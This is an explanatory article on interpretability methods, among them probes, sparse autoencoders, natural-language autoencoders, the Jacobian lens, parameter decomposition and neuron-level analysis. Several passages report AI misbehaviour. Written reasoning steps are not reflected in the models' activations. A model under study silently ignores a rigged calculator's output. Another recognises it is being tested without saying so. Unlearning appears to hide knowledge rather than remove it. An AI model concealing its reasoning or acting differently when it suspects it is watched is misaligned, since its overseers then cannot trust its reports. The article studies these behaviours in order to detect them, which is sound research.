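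The other two tasks were a hint experiment and questions such as who the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse is. Answering that question by reasoning requires identifying Justin Bieber first. All three models often wrote down an intermediate person whom the probe could not detect in their activations. Across the three tasks, agreement between text and probe ranged from 0.448 to 0.759, where 1 is perfect. This measure depends on the accuracy of the probes, which were right in 83% to 91% of held-out cases and may miss a step that the model took.

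The researchers then trained the models with agreement as a reward, and the scores rose by about a quarter on average. On the Bieber questions and the hints, the models changed what they wrote but not how they computed their answers. On multiplication, they changed the computation, so that more of their answers came from the written steps. Training can evidently make a self-report true by changing either the report or the network.

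### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Activation reading uses the model's activations rather than its own words. The simplest tool is the linear probe, which computes a weighted sum w·h + b of an activation h and classifies the input by whether the result is positive. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. For the hint task, Hong and colleagues took the activation at the last token of the hint and labelled each example by whether the hint had shifted the model's probabilities past a threshold.

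A probe reads a network's activations without changing them, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose a network represents the numbers a and b separately. A probe could learn to add them and output a + b even if the network never does.

A probe also finds only what a researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by learning a large set of directions, often called a dictionary, from unlabelled activations. The autoencoder turns an activation h into a list of non-negative numbers z, one for each direction, and then tries to rebuild h from the list:

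z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation ĥ. The second penalises large entries or many nonzero entries in z, so that only a few directions are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The directions are the columns of W₂. They usually have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink z and lengthen the directions without changing ĥ. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate each direction most strongly and labels the direction, for example "Paris".

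The resulting explanation lists which of these features were active on an input. Ablating the "Paris" direction can then show whether the decision depended on it. But the loss contains only activations, not the weights that produced h or the weights that take h as input.

### Activations translated into sentences

Labelling thousands of directions is slow, and a fixed dictionary has gaps. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of numbers with ordinary text. They start with two copies of the language model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to a few hundred words. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Joint training minimises the average of

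‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The descriptions let it recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The formula doesn't require z to make sense to people. The researchers got readable text by first training both copies on summaries that another model had written.

They then used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This suggested a cause in the training data, where the researchers found examples with translated questions but untranslated answers. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance. An attribution graph supported this by showing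 that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

The method also detected signs that the model had recognised that it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, such signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested in its output. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%. The frequency of these signs rose and fell as expected when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic or pushed the activations towards or away from the idea of a test.

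The details in the descriptions are unreliable. Given a text about Korean history, the verbaliser named a specific royal chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes are right more often than specifics, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. More fundamentally, the verbaliser is itself a large language model and could infer things that the activation does not contain. Researchers can partly check a description by editing it and converting it back into an activation. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished couplet, Claude changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

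Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot reveal the algorithms a model implements. In the calculator example, it indicated that 491 came from the model's own earlier work and not from the tool, but it did not show how the model calculated that number.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens takes more account of what happens to an activation afterwards. Anthropic researchers introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It identifies the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. A small change to the activation h at layer ℓ changes the activations at the final layer, and a table of derivatives called the Jacobian records by how much. The method averages this table over many positions and a thousand prompts:

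Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the activation and t′ a position at which its effect appears. The lens then multiplies an activation by Jₗ and applies the model's own final step, which turns activations into scores for words:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗh))

W_U is the matrix of weights in that final step, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component of the activations for the "ant" component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku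 4.5.

This is good evidence that the model answered 8 because it had identified a spider, which is a what-explanation with internal grounds. Sometimes the lens shows several steps in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. This traces one calculation but doesn't show how the weights produced 21 from 4 and 17. The weights might implement carrying, parallel paths like those for 36 + 59, or a lookup of the answer.

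Another experiment shows that a network can hold information without using it for the task at hand. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever task followed. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in, and when it was asked to name a famous author in that language (from García Márquez to Victor Hugo). But when the model was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. A researcher who had only read the lens might have concluded that the model used this information for every task.

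The lens misses a lot. It covers only single-token concepts, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and the components it identifies never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to the averaging, which includes certain positions with very erratic derivatives. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each one, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* cautions that the set of activations the lens can describe is meant to approximate the concepts the model computes with, but is not identical to them.

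### Features of the activations and features of the model

Activations reflect the data that pass through a network as well as the network itself. In 2025, some interpretability researchers argued that this undermines any method that breaks up the activations at one point without considering how the rest of the network uses them. They said such a method will tend to find features of the activations, meaning patterns that summarise those numbers well, when the goal is to find features of the model, meaning the quantities that its later steps use.

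To illustrate their argument, suppose a network is given blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. It stores each as four numbers, which stand for blue, red, square and circle, so a blue square is (1, 0, 1, 0). One later step reads only the colour, by subtracting the second number from the first, and another reads only the shape.

A sparse autoencoder with four directions can reconstruct these activations perfectly in two ways. It can use the network's own directions, which are blue, red, square and circle. Each object then activates two directions with strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. Alternatively, it can use one direction for each whole object. The direction for a blue square is (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2, so a single entry of √2 reconstructs the activation, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", although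 no later step in the network uses any of these combinations.

Adjusting λ doesn't help, since 1.41λ is less than 2λ for any positive λ. A researcher could choose a method that prefers separate colours and shapes, but would need to know in advance that the network treats them separately. The mistake matters in practice because turning off "blue square" removes both the colour and the shape, so a researcher can't tell which one a decision depended on.

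The second example is a layer that approximates x² with ten ReLU units. For x between 0 and 10, the units can compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1), and so on up to ReLU(x − 9), and the layer can output the first value plus twice each of the others. When x is 3, the units hold 3, 2, 1 and seven zeros, so the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. When x is 2.5, the output is 6.5, close to the true 6.25.

The ten activations form a ten-dimensional space, but the next step uses only one direction in it, (1, 2, 2, …, 2). Changes at right angles to that direction don't change the output. For example, adding 2 to the first unit and subtracting 1 from the second turns 3, 2, 1 into 5, 1, 1, and the output is still 9. The activations alone don't show which direction matters. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most, would give the first unit the most weight because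 its values vary most, but the output gives that unit the least weight. A sparse autoencoder would probably find directions for different ranges of x, such as "x is between 2 and 3", and none of them would be x².

Here anyone can find the right direction by looking at the output weights, but in a real network the same units may take part in thousands of overlapping computations, each with its own important direction and unused ones. Many of the features an autoencoder finds could then look meaningful because they respond to related inputs, yet still relate to the next layer in confusing ways.

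One reply in the discussion that followed was that "red square" and "red" are descriptions at different levels, and both can be useful. A network has no words for either, so the researcher is always translating, and someone who knows that the network represents red squares has learned something true. Researchers can also recover the finer description. In the example, the step that reads colour responds to "blue square" and "blue circle" in exactly the same way, so comparing their effects will show that only colour matters there. This seems right for what-explanations, because the composed features are good enough to tell whether a decision rested on the object being a blue square or a red one.

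Another reply was that researchers can choose features partly by their effect on the output, as in some newer autoencoders. The critics answered that this supports their point, because such methods take later computation into account. They added that a network's individual units describe its activations perfectly, yet nobody considers that an explanation, because the whole task is to work out which combinations of units matter.

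In the Jacobian lens experiments, researchers split the model's full representation of a concept into the part that the lens can express and the remainder. The first part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in some category, then swapped the first part for the corresponding part of another item. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a swap of equal size using the remainder. For this task, most of the variance that a reconstruction method is designed to capture had almost no effect. The remainder may well matter for other tasks, so the result shows only that a part's share of the variance is a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

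One response to the argument is to break up the parameters instead of the activations, since the parameters determine which directions later steps use. But an objection raised in the discussion is that parameters alone don't show what the numbers stand for. The same weights might be harmless when used to sort photographs of fruit but dangerous when used to sort patients.

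## Explaining the computation by taking the parameters apart

A network's weight matrices are not visibly divided into parts that do different jobs. Dividing them by neuron would describe the network exactly, but Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that this description would be needlessly long and that its parts would mix unrelated jobs. They proposed instead training a set of vectors that add up to the network's parameters, with each vector doing one job. Researchers call this approach parameter decomposition.

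The approach assumes that a network needs only some of its mechanisms for any one input. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may be spread over several layers, but together they form a single vector in parameter space. Removing that vector from the parameters should change the output on a sentence about the sky but not on a sentence about tax law.

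### Splitting a matrix into pieces

In most current methods, each piece is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column of numbers U and a row of numbers Vᵀ. Multiplying a piece by an activation h gives U(V·h). The piece measures how far h points along V, its reading direction, and adds that amount of U, its writing direction, to the output.

For example, suppose the network that stores objects as (blue, red, square, circle) has a matrix with the rows (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). This matrix is the sum of two pieces. The colour piece has V = (1, −1, 0, 0) and U = (1, 0), and the shape piece has V = (0, 0, 1, −1) and U = (0, 1). For a blue square, (1, 0, 1, 0), the dot product of each V with the input is 1, so the matrix outputs (1, 1). If the rest of the network uses only the colour on this input, deleting the shape piece does not change the network's answer.

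For a real weight matrix W, the decomposition is

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

where c numbers the pieces and Δ is a remainder for whatever they fail to cover. There can be more pieces than W has rows or columns, because a network may carry out more separate computations than it has units.

The same matrix has endlessly many decompositions of this form, so a method needs criteria for choosing one. Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements for their April 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD):

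- Parameter-faithful: the pieces add up to the network's parameters.
- Minimal: as few pieces as possible matter for the output on any one input.
- Mechanistically faithful: any selection of pieces is enough to produce the output on an input, provided it includes the ones that matter there.
- Simple: each piece contains as little computational machinery as possible.

Including Δ satisfies the first requirement exactly. Training also pushes Δ towards zero and treats it as unneeded on every input, to keep real computation out of it. Without the last requirement, the whole network left as a single piece would count as a decomposition.

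### From attributions to random ablations

In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which used parts that were each as large as the whole network. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each part influenced the output. It then kept the k parts with the highest estimates and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. The researchers tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including one that computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons. The method recovered the mechanisms with small errors.

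The method was hard to use on larger networks. Storing a hundred parts takes a hundred times the memory of the network. The researcher also has to guess k in advance, and the toy experiments worked only for a narrow range of guesses. Gradient estimates are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a part.

Later that year, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large parts with rank-one pieces and the gradient estimates with actual ablations. They trained small auxiliary networks to predict, for each piece on each input, an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number m drawn from the range between g and 1:

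m = g + (1 − g)·r, with r random between 0 and 1

Training keeps a piece whole if its importance is 1, but may shrink it by any amount, even to nothing, if its importance is 0. The network built from these altered pieces has to give the same output as the original. The auxiliary networks could ensure this by giving every piece an importance of 1, so training also penalises high importances. A piece should therefore end up with a high importance only where removing it would change the output.

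This method also began on toy networks. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied it to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, but only for two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active pieces. Removing one that was active at "Woods" made "golf" much less likely and mostly didn't affect unrelated facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the piece seems to help the model recall the sport from the athlete, but not the athlete from the sport.

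Christensen and Smith also found a problem with decomposing a model on so little data. Most pieces are left unused, so training can build a new, smaller computation out of them that gives the right answers. The result would explain the decomposition and not the original model. They countered this by replacing only some of the layers at a time, so that the new pieces had to work with the original weights in the other layers.

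### Why unneeded pieces must be removable in any combination

The lookup-table decomposition described earlier, which invents a separate piece for every training example, is an extreme case of the same problem. A network with a single weight shows how this decomposition can pass a simple test. Suppose the network multiplies its input by 2 and has three training examples. Someone invents a piece of size 2 for each example and adds a fourth piece of size −4 that no example needs. The pieces add up to the network's weight, since 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2. On each example, removing all the supposedly unneeded pieces leaves the correct value of 2, and so does removing nothing.

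Removing only some of the unneeded pieces shows that the decomposition is deceptive. If the example's own piece stays on with one of the others, the weight becomes 4 and the output doubles. Mechanistic faithfulness rules out this decomposition because it requires the output to be right no matter which unneeded pieces are removed.

The strict requirement also counts two pieces as important on an input where they cancel out. If one piece adds 3 to an output and the other subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3.

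The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose one set of pieces explains the output on one sentence, and a different set explains the output on another. If the decomposition is sound, the network made from both sets still gives the right output on both sentences. With the invented pieces of size 2, combining the explanations of two examples would give a weight of 4 and spoil both. With a sound decomposition, a researcher could in principle keep combining explanations to cover a kind of task, and eventually the whole model. This is how parameter decomposition is meant to get from a trace of one case to a how-explanation of a whole class.

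Nobody can check every combination of thousands of pieces, and random removals may easily miss the harmful ones. VPD therefore also searches for them. At each training step, an algorithm adjusts the amounts by which it removes the unneeded pieces so as to push the output as far as possible from the original. The pieces and their predicted importances then have to improve until this attack does less damage. The full training objective has five terms:

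L = β₁·L_attack + β₂·L_random + β₃·L_importance + β₄·L_frequency + β₅·L_remainder

The first two penalise changes in the output under the worst removals found and under random ones. The third keeps importances low, and the fifth keeps Δ small. The frequency term penalises a piece more heavily the more often it matters. It is meant to separate unrelated jobs that share a single rank-one matrix, a problem Bushnaq and colleagues noticed in some decompositions. The piece would do one job when its reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

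The importances come from one large auxiliary network, which takes in the model's activations at every layer and every word, including words later in the text. Its eight layers alone contain about 400 million parameters, roughly six times as many as the model it was used to decompose. So although each piece is simple, the rule that determines when it matters is inside a network that nobody has interpreted.

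### What the pieces of a small language model do

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text and code. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, which were all of the model's matrices except those that convert tokens into activations and back. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these mattered at any one token.

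The researchers compared prediction errors to see how much of the model this captures. They also checked at what point in its original training the model had reached the same error.

| Version of the model | Prediction loss | Share of training compute for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces randomly reduced | 2.84 | 26.9% |
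| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Late in training, a model improves so slowly that a small difference in loss can represent a lot of training. With only the pieces that supposedly matter, the model predicts text about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. An account based on those pieces alone therefore leaves out much of what the model learned after that.

The number of pieces looks more like a fact about the model. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted slightly differently. By comparison, transcoders, which are trained to replace parts of a network by rebuilding each layer's output from a large dictionary of features, used nearly all the room they were given for more features, mostly by splitting broad features into narrow ones. In VPD,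 splitting a piece into several near-copies doesn't help, because the copies would sometimes be active at the same time and their outputs would add up.

VPD also needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy when each method used its usual training objective. That advantage disappeared when both used the same objectives, though VPD still performed better on tests it had not been trained for.

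The pieces are most informative in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. In each layer, a query matrix and a key matrix together determine how much one token attends to each earlier one, and a value matrix and an output matrix determine what it copies from those tokens. Each layer in this model divides this work among six heads. Researchers have usually studied heads one at a time.

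When the query and key matrices are split into pieces, the attention score is a sum over all pairs of one query piece and one key piece. Each pair contributes the product of three numbers: how strongly the query piece reads the current token, how well the two pieces' writing directions match at the distance between the tokens, and how strongly the key piece reads the earlier token. For a given distance, the second number depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it without running the model.

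One such pair makes the model attend to the most recent tokens. Both of its pieces matter on more than 96% of tokens, and their writing directions match best at short distances. Most of this attention occurs in head 1 of the second layer, but the pair's weights are spread across several heads, so studying head 1 alone would have revealed only part of the mechanism. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query piece in that layer had no visible effect.

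A second pair detects phrases such as "it is" and "it seems". Its query piece responds to verbs such as "be", "seem" and "become", and its key piece responds to the word "it", so "he is" does not activate it. The pair sometimes mistakenly links a verb late in a text to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. This is unsurprising given the product rule, because the score rises whenever both words are present at a suitable distance, whatever the grammar. Someone who knew only that the model uses "it is" to predict the next word, and not how it detects the phrase, would have no reason to expect this error.

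### From "princess" to "her"

A model computes a prediction through many layers in a row. For the text "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. To find out which pieces this prediction depends on, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set that kept "her" likely even under attack. Their search produced a set of 150 pieces, and they drew an attribution graph of how these pieces influence each other.

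The strongest path starts at "princess". Pieces in the first layer respond to this word with the same signal they produce for other female names and words. Value and output pieces in the last attention layer then carry the signal to the next token, "lost", through a general tendency to attend to recent tokens. Removing the output piece at the end of this path changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other main path starts at "lost". It detects a verb and makes a group of pronouns, including "her", more likely.

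The researchers also repeated the search without the attack, looking only for pieces that could produce "her" when everything else was off. They found just six, which lay almost exactly on the two main paths. On their own, these six predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the complete model, and they also work for "The lady lost". But when an attack switches some of the other pieces partly back on, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. Anyone who used only the simpler test would miss this and probably conclude that the six pieces are the mechanism.

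The six pieces are therefore sufficient, but they leave out much of what the model uses, including whatever suppresses the computations that favour other words. The set of 150 does much better, keeping the probability of "her" at 0.443 under attack, though this is still below the original. Nobody has worked out what all 150 pieces do.

For "The prince lost", the same procedure found 160 pieces, 95 of which also appeared at the same place in the graph for the princess. The path from "prince" was less specific and included pieces that are active in both male and female contexts. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six main pieces for the prince, the model predicted "his". This suggests that "his" is the default and that "princess" has to override it. Someone who saw only the two outputs might have guessed that the model treats the two words symmetrically.

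Another case shows that keeping only the important pieces can be misleading. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second attention layer's output pieces at "v" from the complete model lowered this probability to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from the graph with all unneeded pieces off left it at almost exactly 1. The complete model evidently relies on pieces that the reduced one can do without. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits, because it used similar tests without an attack.

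### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They found several pieces in the third layer that are active at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly active at colons in ordinary text. In one of these pieces, they replaced the writing direction with the direction that makes the token "o" more likely and left the reading direction unchanged. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

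The hand edit needed no training, and one sentence can describe what it does. For comparison, the researchers used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix, to make the model produce "o" in the same places while changing its other predictions as little as possible. With 10 training examples, LoRA changed other predictions near emoticons less than the hand edit did, but changed predictions elsewhere more. With 947 examples, it did better than the hand edit on both measures.

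So fine-tuning still works better when there are enough examples. The hand edit also depended on a decomposition that took far more computation than either LoRA run, although one decomposition could be used for many edits. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case. They chose emoticons because a few pieces of the model seemed to handle only emoticons, and nobody knows how many other behaviours are as easy to isolate.

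The edit is good evidence that this piece influences the endings of emoticons. Goodfire takes it to show that VPD has identified mechanisms the model really uses, but a successful edit requires only that the piece is active in the right places and that its output affects the prediction. A direction found in the activations could meet both conditions, so the edit gives little evidence about whether the other pieces match the model's steps.

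### How far the decomposition holds

The decomposition only partly meets VPD's own standard. After training, the researchers searched again for harmful removals and measured the divergence between the outputs of the original and altered models, which is zero when the two make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore ruins the model's predictions.

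Perfect resistance may be the wrong goal, though. Every unused piece adds a little noise, and a search can find ways to make the noise from thousands of pieces add up until the output changes. A decomposition that had to survive this might need to count almost every piece as important on every input, and it would then explain very little. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much resistance is enough. They suggest asking which pieces someone might realistically want to remove, and on which inputs. This is sensible advice for someone planning an edit, but it is less helpful for deciding whether explanations of single sentences will combine into an explanation of the whole model.

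The other main gap is that nobody can calculate the output from an attribution graph alone. That would take a computational graph, which also specifies the functions connecting the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues call their explanations incomplete for this reason.

The arrows can also be wrong about the size of an influence. Suppose a piece adds 7 to one earlier word's attention score, so a token gives that word 99.9% of its attention and another word the rest. Changing the 7 slightly hardly affects the attention, so a gradient-based arrow would have a strength of only about 0.006. But removing the piece would make the two scores equal and cut the first word's share of the attention to 50%.

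Most of the missing functions describe how pieces interact at a nonlinearity. When several pieces feed the same neuron, each one's contribution depends on the others. In a first study of these interactions, Bushnaq and colleagues found them simpler than they might have been, but they don't consider this conclusive. So far, VPD provides a list of candidate parts, a rough map of their influences, and exact rules for some steps, such as the attention scores.

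### Pieces tied to features, and models trained with few connections

VPD's pieces come without labels, and someone still has to find out what they read and write. Cao and colleagues built this information into the training in September 2026. Their method learns a dictionary of activation features, much like a sparse autoencoder, and pairs every feature with one rank-one piece. A piece is on exactly when its feature is active:

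ŷ = Σ_c g_c (V_c·x) U_c, with g_c = 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise

Here x is the input to one weight matrix, and training makes ŷ match that matrix's real output. VPD instead evaluates pieces by their effect on the model's final output, which may be many layers later. Cao and colleagues argue that using the matrix's own output as the target makes their method easier to train on deep models.

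They compared the two methods on one matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four excerpts on which a piece was active and one excerpt belonging to another piece, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The language model succeeded 68% of the time with the new method's pieces and 37% with VPD's on GPT-2 small, and 57% and 22% on Qwen-3-8B. With the new method, removing the pieces linked to a chosen feature in Qwen had an effect 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as removing random pieces did. With VPD, the ratio was 0.9, no better than chance.

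These results come from the developers of a rival method, who applied VPD to single matrices, whereas its own developers had decomposed all the layers together. Still, the results suggest that VPD will need changes to work on larger models. Cao and colleagues left out from their new method the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. The resulting pieces are easier to recognise, but the method has less protection against the kind of false decomposition that the requirement was meant to exclude.

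They also show that a transcoder, which researchers usually class as an activation method, is a special case of their parameter decomposition scheme. So whether a method deals with activations or parameters matters less than whether its parts add up to the real weights and survive ablation.

Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for a mechanism that earlier researchers had found at the level of whole attention heads. Given the text "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Cao and colleagues found pieces of the matrices that respond to repeated names and feed a later head, which helps the model avoid the repeated name. Removing one query piece and one key piece from that head's weights suppressed most of its attention to the repeated name. They only partly understood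 several pieces with similar behaviour.

Another option is to train a network that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they could cut the model down to a small circuit whose parts often matched natural concepts and whose connections a person could follow.

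A circuit of this kind is closer to a computational graph than anything VPD has produced, because all of its remaining weights and nonlinearities can be read. But sparser weights make a model less capable for its size, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Such a circuit also explains a model they trained for the purpose, not the ordinary models that people use, though they reported some early results on linking sparse models to existing dense ones.

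### The return to neurons

All these methods assume that a network's own neurons are poor units for dividing up its computation. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay that he called a working hypothesis. Cammarata was one of the researchers behind the 2020 article *Zoom In*, which described a unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such units had convinced much of the field that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron when they run out of neurons. Cammarata now considers that mostly a misreading. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks that the unit in *Zoom In* detects a V shape common to cats and cars.

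Part of Cammarata's evidence comes from the same image classifier, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense to the researchers who first studied them. In a version with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, Cammarata finds 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

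Two groups published more technical results in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they fire. In the parts of a 35-billion-parameter language model that the researchers tested, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons available for each token, and the prediction loss rose by just 2.9%.

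In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what a neuron adds to the model's activations rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the New Testament, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly stand for concepts related to the fact.

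This matters for how-explanations because a neuron already has the form that parameter decomposition is meant to find. Its incoming weights read the activations and its outgoing weights write a fixed direction, with a nonlinearity in between. Identifying the neurons takes no extra training, and they add up to the network exactly. If most neurons can be interpreted, there is much less reason to invent other parts, at least outside the attention layers, which have no such neurons.

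Three other researchers were less impressed, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall state of the field. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

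Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. A neuron can have a clear main function even if nobody knows how the model combines it with thousands of others to reach an answer. Even a complete list of these functions would be closer to a very detailed what-explanation than to an account of the steps. Hilton's objection seems right on this point, though the neuron results make finding those steps look easier than before.

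The number of neurons is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per token. Even if each neuron is readable, the explanation of a single token may be too long for anyone to read.

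### How much of this applies to frontier models

The methods that come closest to explaining how a model's parameters compute a decision have been tried on the smallest models. VPD has decomposed a model with 67 million parameters. Cao and colleagues have decomposed GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million, but only a single matrix of Qwen-3-8B. Today's largest models are more than ten thousand times as big as the one VPD decomposed.

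Research on neurons can cover larger models because it doesn't require training anything. Cammarata writes that it is now possible to understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether these techniques work on the leading companies' own models, whose architectures are secret, but expects that at least some of the techniques would.

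Neurons already have some practical uses in open models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text, which worked better than searching for keywords but usually less well than a trained classifier. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead, and neurons helped them see how. That finding is about how the model changed as well as what it outputs, but it falls well short of a full account of the model's algorithm.

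Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into understandable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that over the past year the team had turned to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for bad intentions that they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or what in the context drove its decision. These questions call for a what-explanation, which is still the only kind anyone can give for the largest models.

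## The argument that explanations through parameters are more causal

The lack of how-explanations for the largest models matters more if explanations through parameters are not only more detailed but also more causal. The argument for that view combines claims from several authors and has four premises:

1. An explanation is causal to the extent that it says what would change if someone intervened. This idea comes from the philosopher James Woodward.
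2. Activations are the results of computation, while parameters and nonlinearities do the computing. Bushnaq and colleagues hold this view.
3. An account of the parameters therefore answers what-if questions that an account of the activations leaves open, such as what an edit would do or how the model would behave on unfamiliar data. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as a practical reason for their work.
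4. A what-explanation may name something that only accompanies the decision, or it may be a story that the model produces afterwards. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn about the first problem. Claude's claim to have carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59 is an example of the second.

### Causes as things one could change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* reviews several theories of causation, including Woodward's. They all start from the idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way changes E. On this view, a barometer's fall doesn't cause the storm that follows, because moving the needle wouldn't start a storm.

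The words "in the right way" matter because a manipulation can have side effects. Patients who take a useless drug may recover faster because they expect it to work, and a careless experimenter would then credit the drug. Woodward therefore sets four conditions for an intervention that tests whether X causes Y:

- The intervention alone determines the value of X.
- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
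- Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It does not change Y's other causes, except any that lie between X and Y.

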